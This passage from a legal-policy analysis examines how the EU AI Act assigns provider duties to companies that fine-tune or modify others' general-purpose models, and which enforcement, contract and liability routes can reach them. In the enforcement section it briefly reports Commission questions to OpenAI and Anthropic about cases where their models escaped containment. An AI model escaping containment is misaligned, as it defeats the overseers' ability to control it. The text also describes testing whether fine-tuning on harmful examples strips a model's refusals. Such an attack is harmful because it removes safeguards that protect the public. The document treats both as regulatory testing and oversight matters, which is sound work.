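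If the higher estimate is right, the criterion gives a sensible result. Moonshot would have no Article 55 duties for Kimi K2.5 unless the Commission designated the model, while Cursor, which did most of the training, would have to test Composer 2. But the public could not have applied the criterion until users identified Kimi K2.5 as the base.

Other companies are likely to face the same question. VentureBeat reports that the most capable and permissively licensed open models come disproportionately from Chinese laboratories. If such a model qualifies for the open-source exemptions, its provider does not need an EU representative, so the European company that modifies it may be the easiest for the AI Office to contact.

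### Developers that exclude the EU

Under paragraph 59 of the guidelines, a company can become a provider without using any training compute. This happens when it builds a model into a system sold in the EU even though the model's developer has excluded distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way".

Some licences exclude the EU. Tencent's 2024 licence for Hunyuan-Large permits use only in a territory that leaves out the EU, which seems clear enough. Meta's 2025 terms for Llama 4 withhold the licence from people living in the EU and companies based there, but not from end users of products that contain the model. An American company can therefore sell a Llama 4 product to European customers. Since Meta allows this use on the EU market, it probably remains the model's provider.

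A company that built a European product on Hunyuan-Large without permission would become the provider and break Tencent's licence. If Tencent gave permission in a separate contract, it would no longer be excluding the EU and would presumably be the provider itself. Paragraph 59 therefore mainly affects companies that ignore or overlook a licence.

Recital 109 limits an ordinary modifier's duties to its modification, but a company caught by paragraph 59 is the provider of the whole model, so its duties are heavier. It would have to document training it took no part in and, if the model had systemic risk, also carry out the Article 55 duties. The open-source exemptions would not apply, because they require a licence that lets everyone use the model, and a licence that excludes the EU does not.

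Developers could use the rule to avoid responsibility by excluding the EU in their licence while leaving the weights available for download there. The Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market. It does not explain whether a licence term excluding the EU changes this if people there can still download the weights.

The rule also applies only to companies that build the model into a system. Someone who fine-tunes an excluded model and publishes the new weights would still be subject to the one-third criterion.

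### Uploaders without a business

An individual who releases a model free of charge can be its provider, but only if the release is part of a commercial activity. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, occasional supply by a hobbyist generally does not count as commercial, though this depends on factors such as how regular the supply is and what the supplier intends.

A student who uploads one fine-tuned model is unlikely to be a provider, even if the training used a lot of compute or the model is dangerous. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other products is acting commercially. Someone who publishes new models every week and uses them to advertise paid consulting is harder to classify.

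When a volunteer project counts as commercial, the European Commission usually considers the coordinator to be the provider, though the provider may be the group as a whole. A volunteer who organised a project could therefore be its provider without having done any of the training.

Most hobbyists can't afford enough compute to come near the threshold for large models. One third of Kimi K2.5's training compute would cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour, assuming H100 chips running at half their peak speed. The language model with the least training compute in the Commission's annex took 7.5×10^22 FLOP, and a third of that would cost about $28,000. A small research group could afford that, but for a model of that size it would normally have only the duties in Article 53.

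Anonymous uploads are difficult to regulate even when they are commercial. The provider is the person who uploads the model, not the repository that hosts it, and the Commission has to identify that person before it can impose a fine.

The guidelines also leave a gap when a company builds a product on a hobbyist's model. If the hobbyist made a large modification but was not acting commercially, the company is the first to place the modified version on the market. But the Act's definition requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and the company did neither. Paragraph 59 would solve this if the hobbyist had excluded the EU, but the Commission has no equivalent rule for a model whose developer was not acting commercially.

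### What open-source organisations and safety researchers want

Open-source organisations have mainly sought to protect people who develop and share models together. In a 2023 policy paper on the draft Act, Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and others asked legislators to clarify that collaborative development and publication in a public repository would not by themselves make someone subject to the Act's requirements. They also wanted proportionate rules for large models. The high compute threshold and the commercial-activity requirement give them much of what they asked for on derivatives, but not for the original providers of systemic-risk models.

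Many safety researchers worry more about the original release, because a developer cannot take it back. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argue that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and suggest other ways of sharing access. Williams and colleagues' proposal that original developers test likely modifications is especially important for open weights, because the developer must test before release for the results to affect its decision. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss is an example of such testing.

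These demands are partly compatible, because a developer can test a model thoroughly before release without placing any duty on the people who later modify it. They conflict if the tests show that cheap fine-tuning would make the model seriously dangerous. The developer would then have to find safeguards that survive further training or keep the weights private. Duties on modifiers would not solve the problem, because someone planning to use the model for an attack would ignore them.

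## What can reach a modified model below the threshold?

The biotechnology company that fine-tunes a model on unpublished virus data stays far below the one-third threshold. The law offers other ways to reach such a model, although critics of the criterion conclude that nobody will test it. The table lists these ways roughly in the order in which they could take effect.

| Route | Who acts | When | Does it produce a test for dangerous capabilities? |
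|---|---|---|---|
| Original provider's risk assessment | Original provider | Before it releases its own model, and continuously afterwards | Yes, for changes it can foresee, if its model is in the systemic-risk tier |
| Contract | Original provider and modifier | Before the modification | Only if the contract requires one |
| Rules for high-risk systems | Modifier | Before release, but only from December 2027 | No, they test the system for its intended use |
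| Finding of a significant change | Commission | Usually after it learns of the model | Yes, if the modified model is in the systemic-risk tier |
| Designation | Commission, sometimes after an expert alert | Usually after it learns of the model | Yes, if somebody counts as the model's provider |
| Product liability | Injured people and courts | After harm | Not directly |

### The original provider's assessment

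The provider of a systemic-risk model must assess the risks of its use for as long as the model is on the market. Orrick thinks this provider stays responsible for modifications below the threshold and cites recital 114, which calls for continuous risk assessment.

Signatories of the Code of Practice need to test what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model. They also need safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. Before publishing a model's weights, a signatory should therefore check whether fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful examples is enough to remove the model's refusals.

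This is the only route now in force that requires tests for dangerous capabilities before a small modification reaches the market. But the provider tests its own imitation of a modification, and the real one may be more dangerous. For example, the provider could train the model on published virology papers to see how much the model's skills improve, but it couldn't train it on the biotechnology company's unpublished results.

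Signatories must also update their model report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Learning of the biotechnology company's results could give them such grounds. But Orrick notes that the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so the provider might never learn of the results.

This route also fails when the original model is outside the systemic-risk tier, as Kimi K2.5 appears to be.

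### Contracts

A contract can give the original provider the information that the Act does not. Besides reporting duties and audits, Orrick suggests requiring the modifier to:

- supply enough documentation for the provider to meet its own duties under the Act;
- pay for updates to the provider's regulatory disclosures;
- reimburse fines that result from the modifier's breach;
- accept limits on the kinds of modification it may make.

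Orrick also suggests a clause stating that a licensee becomes the provider if it releases the model under its own name. Such a clause can settle which of the two companies bears the costs, but the Commission would still decide for itself who the provider is.

None of these terms requires a safety test. A developer could add one that does, for example by requiring customers to test each modified version on a standard set of biology questions before release. Limits on training data could be more useful here. If the licence required permission to train on pathogen data, the developer would learn of a risk it had not foreseen when the biotechnology company asked.

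Reimbursement clauses offer less protection than they seem to. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which a biotechnology company with 50 employees could not repay. The developer would do better to require testing.

All of this works much better for closed models than for open weights, whose modifiers may be anonymous.

### The rules for high-risk systems

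Article 25 can make a company the provider of a high-risk AI system however little compute it used, because provider status under that article depends mainly on the system's use. The list of high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview does not include helping with virology research, so these rules would probably not apply to the biotechnology company's model.

Article 25 works differently, as an example in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows. A company connects a general-purpose AI system to a recruiting tool that ranks applicants from their CVs. The company has trained nothing, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose. CERRE is a think tank, and the series this paper belongs to received support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft.

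In another example, a retailer uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. It starts using the system to assess employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. This is probably a substantial modification, unless the original conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, anticipated the changes. Retraining the same system on the latest twelve months of applications is a harder case, because it looks like maintenance but could change how the system treats different groups.

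The original assessment is the baseline for judging a change. General-purpose systems usually have none, so CERRE concludes that the test for substantial modification does not transfer directly to them. Hacker and Holweg's proposal to apply Article 25 to models by analogy has the same problem, because a court that accepted the analogy would still have to find another baseline.

It can even be unclear which uses are high-risk. Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes a provider as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, even if people check the results. CERRE is less certain about staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise or compare CVs. It warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

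When these rules apply, they require checks before release, but the checks concern the system's intended use. A hospital that fine-tuned a model to prioritise emergency patients would have to check its accuracy and how it treats different groups, but not whether it could help somebody design a virus.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. For now, a company that fine-tunes a model for hiring can be subject to neither the high-risk duties nor those in Article 55.

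### A finding that the model has changed significantly

Under the governing rule, in paragraph 62 of the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes a provider if its modification changes the model significantly. The rule contains no compute figure, so the Commission could find that the biotechnology company became a provider by training the model on virus data for a few days.

If the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the company would then owe all the Article 55 duties, including adversarial testing. This is the most direct answer to the objection that modifications below the one-third threshold escape testing. If neither the original nor the modified model was in the tier, the finding would bring only the Article 53 duties. For the Article 55 duties to apply, the Commission would also have to designate the modified model.

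A company can apply the rule to itself before release, and a cautious one could ask the AI Office for its view. But it does not have to notify anyone of a modification below the one-third threshold, which gives it a reason not to ask. The Commission will therefore usually learn of the model from its release, a complaint or an incident.

The Commission would also struggle to fine a company after a late finding. Article 101 permits fines only for intentional or negligent infringements, and a company that used 1% of the original compute could reply that it had relied on the Commission's criterion. That defence would be weaker if the company's staff had warned that the training data was dangerous. The Commission could still require an evaluation from then on, but by then people might have been using the model for months.

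### Designation and expert alerts

The Commission can designate a model under *Article 52* without waiting for a qualified alert, a reasoned warning from the Act's scientific panel. *Recital 113* covers models that meet the conditions for the systemic-risk tier but were unknown to the Commission. The Commission lists evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for designation.

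Designation puts a model in the systemic-risk tier but does not decide who its provider is. For a modification below the one-third threshold, the Commission could treat the modified version as still being the original model, which would make the original provider responsible for a change it did not make and may be unable to reverse. To treat the version as a new model instead, the Commission would first have to find a significant change that made the modifier its provider. Designation can therefore impose Article 55 duties on a modifier that is not already a provider only in combination with paragraph 62.

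The usefulness of designation depends on the starting model. If the biotechnology company modified a model that was already in the tier, designation would add little, because the problem would be the lack of a responsible provider. If it started from Kimi K2.5, the Commission would have to both make a designation and find that the change was significant before the company had to test the result under Article 55.

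#### How an alert would work

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, it may alert the Commission if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The Commission may then use its investigative powers to assess the matter. The first ground could cover a modified model of any size.

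An alert must also give the contact point of the provider of the systemic-risk model concerned, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu, so there has to be a provider to name. The panel could probably name the original provider, or argue that the modifier has become one, so this requirement would complicate an alert about a modified model but not prevent it.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), panel members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative at any time, but a majority of the panel (31 of its 60 members) must agree to send it. With the support of at least a third of the panel, the member leading the work can ask the AI Office to request information the experts need from a provider. The AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

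The experts could get evidence more easily for open-weight models, because they could download the modified version and test it themselves. For a closed model, they would depend on public access, a cooperative company or the Commission's powers. The panel has relevant expertise. Its members, listed on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, include Anderljung and Pacchiardi, who each co-wrote one of the proposals on modified models discussed above.

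*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission originally planned to rely on alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. But it did not appoint the experts until June 2026, about two months before those powers began.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's enforcement powers by article:

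| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model. Before it orders measures under Article 93, it will usually hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

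Article 92 matters most for a modified model that nobody has tested, because it lets the Commission run the evaluation itself or appoint experts to do so. But these powers are directed at providers. A modifier below the threshold could object that it is not a provider, and the Commission would have to answer that objection under paragraph 62.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55. Cornelißen notes that most recipients had not already been in informal contact with the AI Office.

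The Commission's later enforcement has focused on the largest original developers. In the autumn, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case where their models had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The scientific panel contributed some of these questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

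As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a qualified alert, a designation, or a request about one company's modification of another's model. The published accounts do not identify every company that received the August requests, so a modifier may have been among them. The panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work when it met on 23 November.

The lack of cases covers only four months of enforcement, so it does not show that the Commission is unwilling to act against modifiers. The Commission had also signalled other priorities. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the AI Office would probably begin with problems common to all providers, and a dangerous modification by one small company is not one of those.

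#### How the Commission would find out

The AI Office has opened several reporting channels, including one for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models. An employee of the biotechnology company could probably use this channel if the company also supplied an AI system. Companies that build systems on a general-purpose model can report its provider through another channel, and a third is for complaints about providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, according to the European Commission.

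All three channels are for reporting possible breaches of the Act. A modifier with no Article 55 duties does not breach that article by skipping the tests, so an employee might reasonably think there was nothing to report. The channels would work better for modified models if the AI Office also invited reports of dangerous capabilities.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. The problem is greater with modifiers, because a company that decides it is below the threshold declares nothing for anyone to verify.

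### Product liability

If nobody tests a modified model and it injures someone, the modifier may have to pay compensation. The EU's Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024, now explicitly covers software, including AI. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available becomes a manufacturer itself. Member states have until December 2026 to write the new rules into national law.

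Hacker and Holweg argue that any company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also count as a new manufacturer under the directive. The directive relies on product-safety law to define "substantial modification". Under the EU's general product-safety rules, a modification is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it, it changes the hazard or increases the risk, and someone other than the end user made it. Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act's definition should apply instead, because the Act is the more specific law and a single definition would be simpler.

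The biotechnology company's training could easily meet the general definition, which does not mention compute, and it could also be substantial under Hacker and Holweg's scanning test. But if a court accepted their view that the two laws should match, and applied it using the Commission's one-third criterion, a modifier below the threshold would be neither a provider nor a manufacturer. Liability under the directive would then fail in the same cases where nobody had a duty to test. Courts do not have to follow the Commission's guidelines, and the general definition would protect injured people better.

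The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. It also helps claimants with rules on disclosing evidence and, in some situations, presumptions that a product was defective or caused the harm. A new manufacturer is not liable for defects outside the part it modified.

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by comparing the two versions of the model, as they also propose for testing, and this can make both companies liable. Suppose a modified model recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in 40 of 1,000 trials, and the original does so in 15, a statistically significant number. An injured patient might then be able to claim from either company. This comparison would evaluate the model only for the harm in dispute, and only after somebody had suffered it.

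Other harms, such as discrimination and defamation, fall under national law, where liability often depends on whether a company took reasonable care. In a 2013 case about defamatory autocomplete suggestions, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat companies that modify generative models similarly, and to use the AI Act's provider duties as a guide to reasonable care. Those duties would be a less useful guide in a claim against a modifier that doesn't have them.

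The prospect of paying damages can persuade a company to test its model before release, and an insurer might require testing. This incentive is much weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary injuries, because a company with €5 million in assets can lose only €5 million, even if it causes €5 billion in damage.
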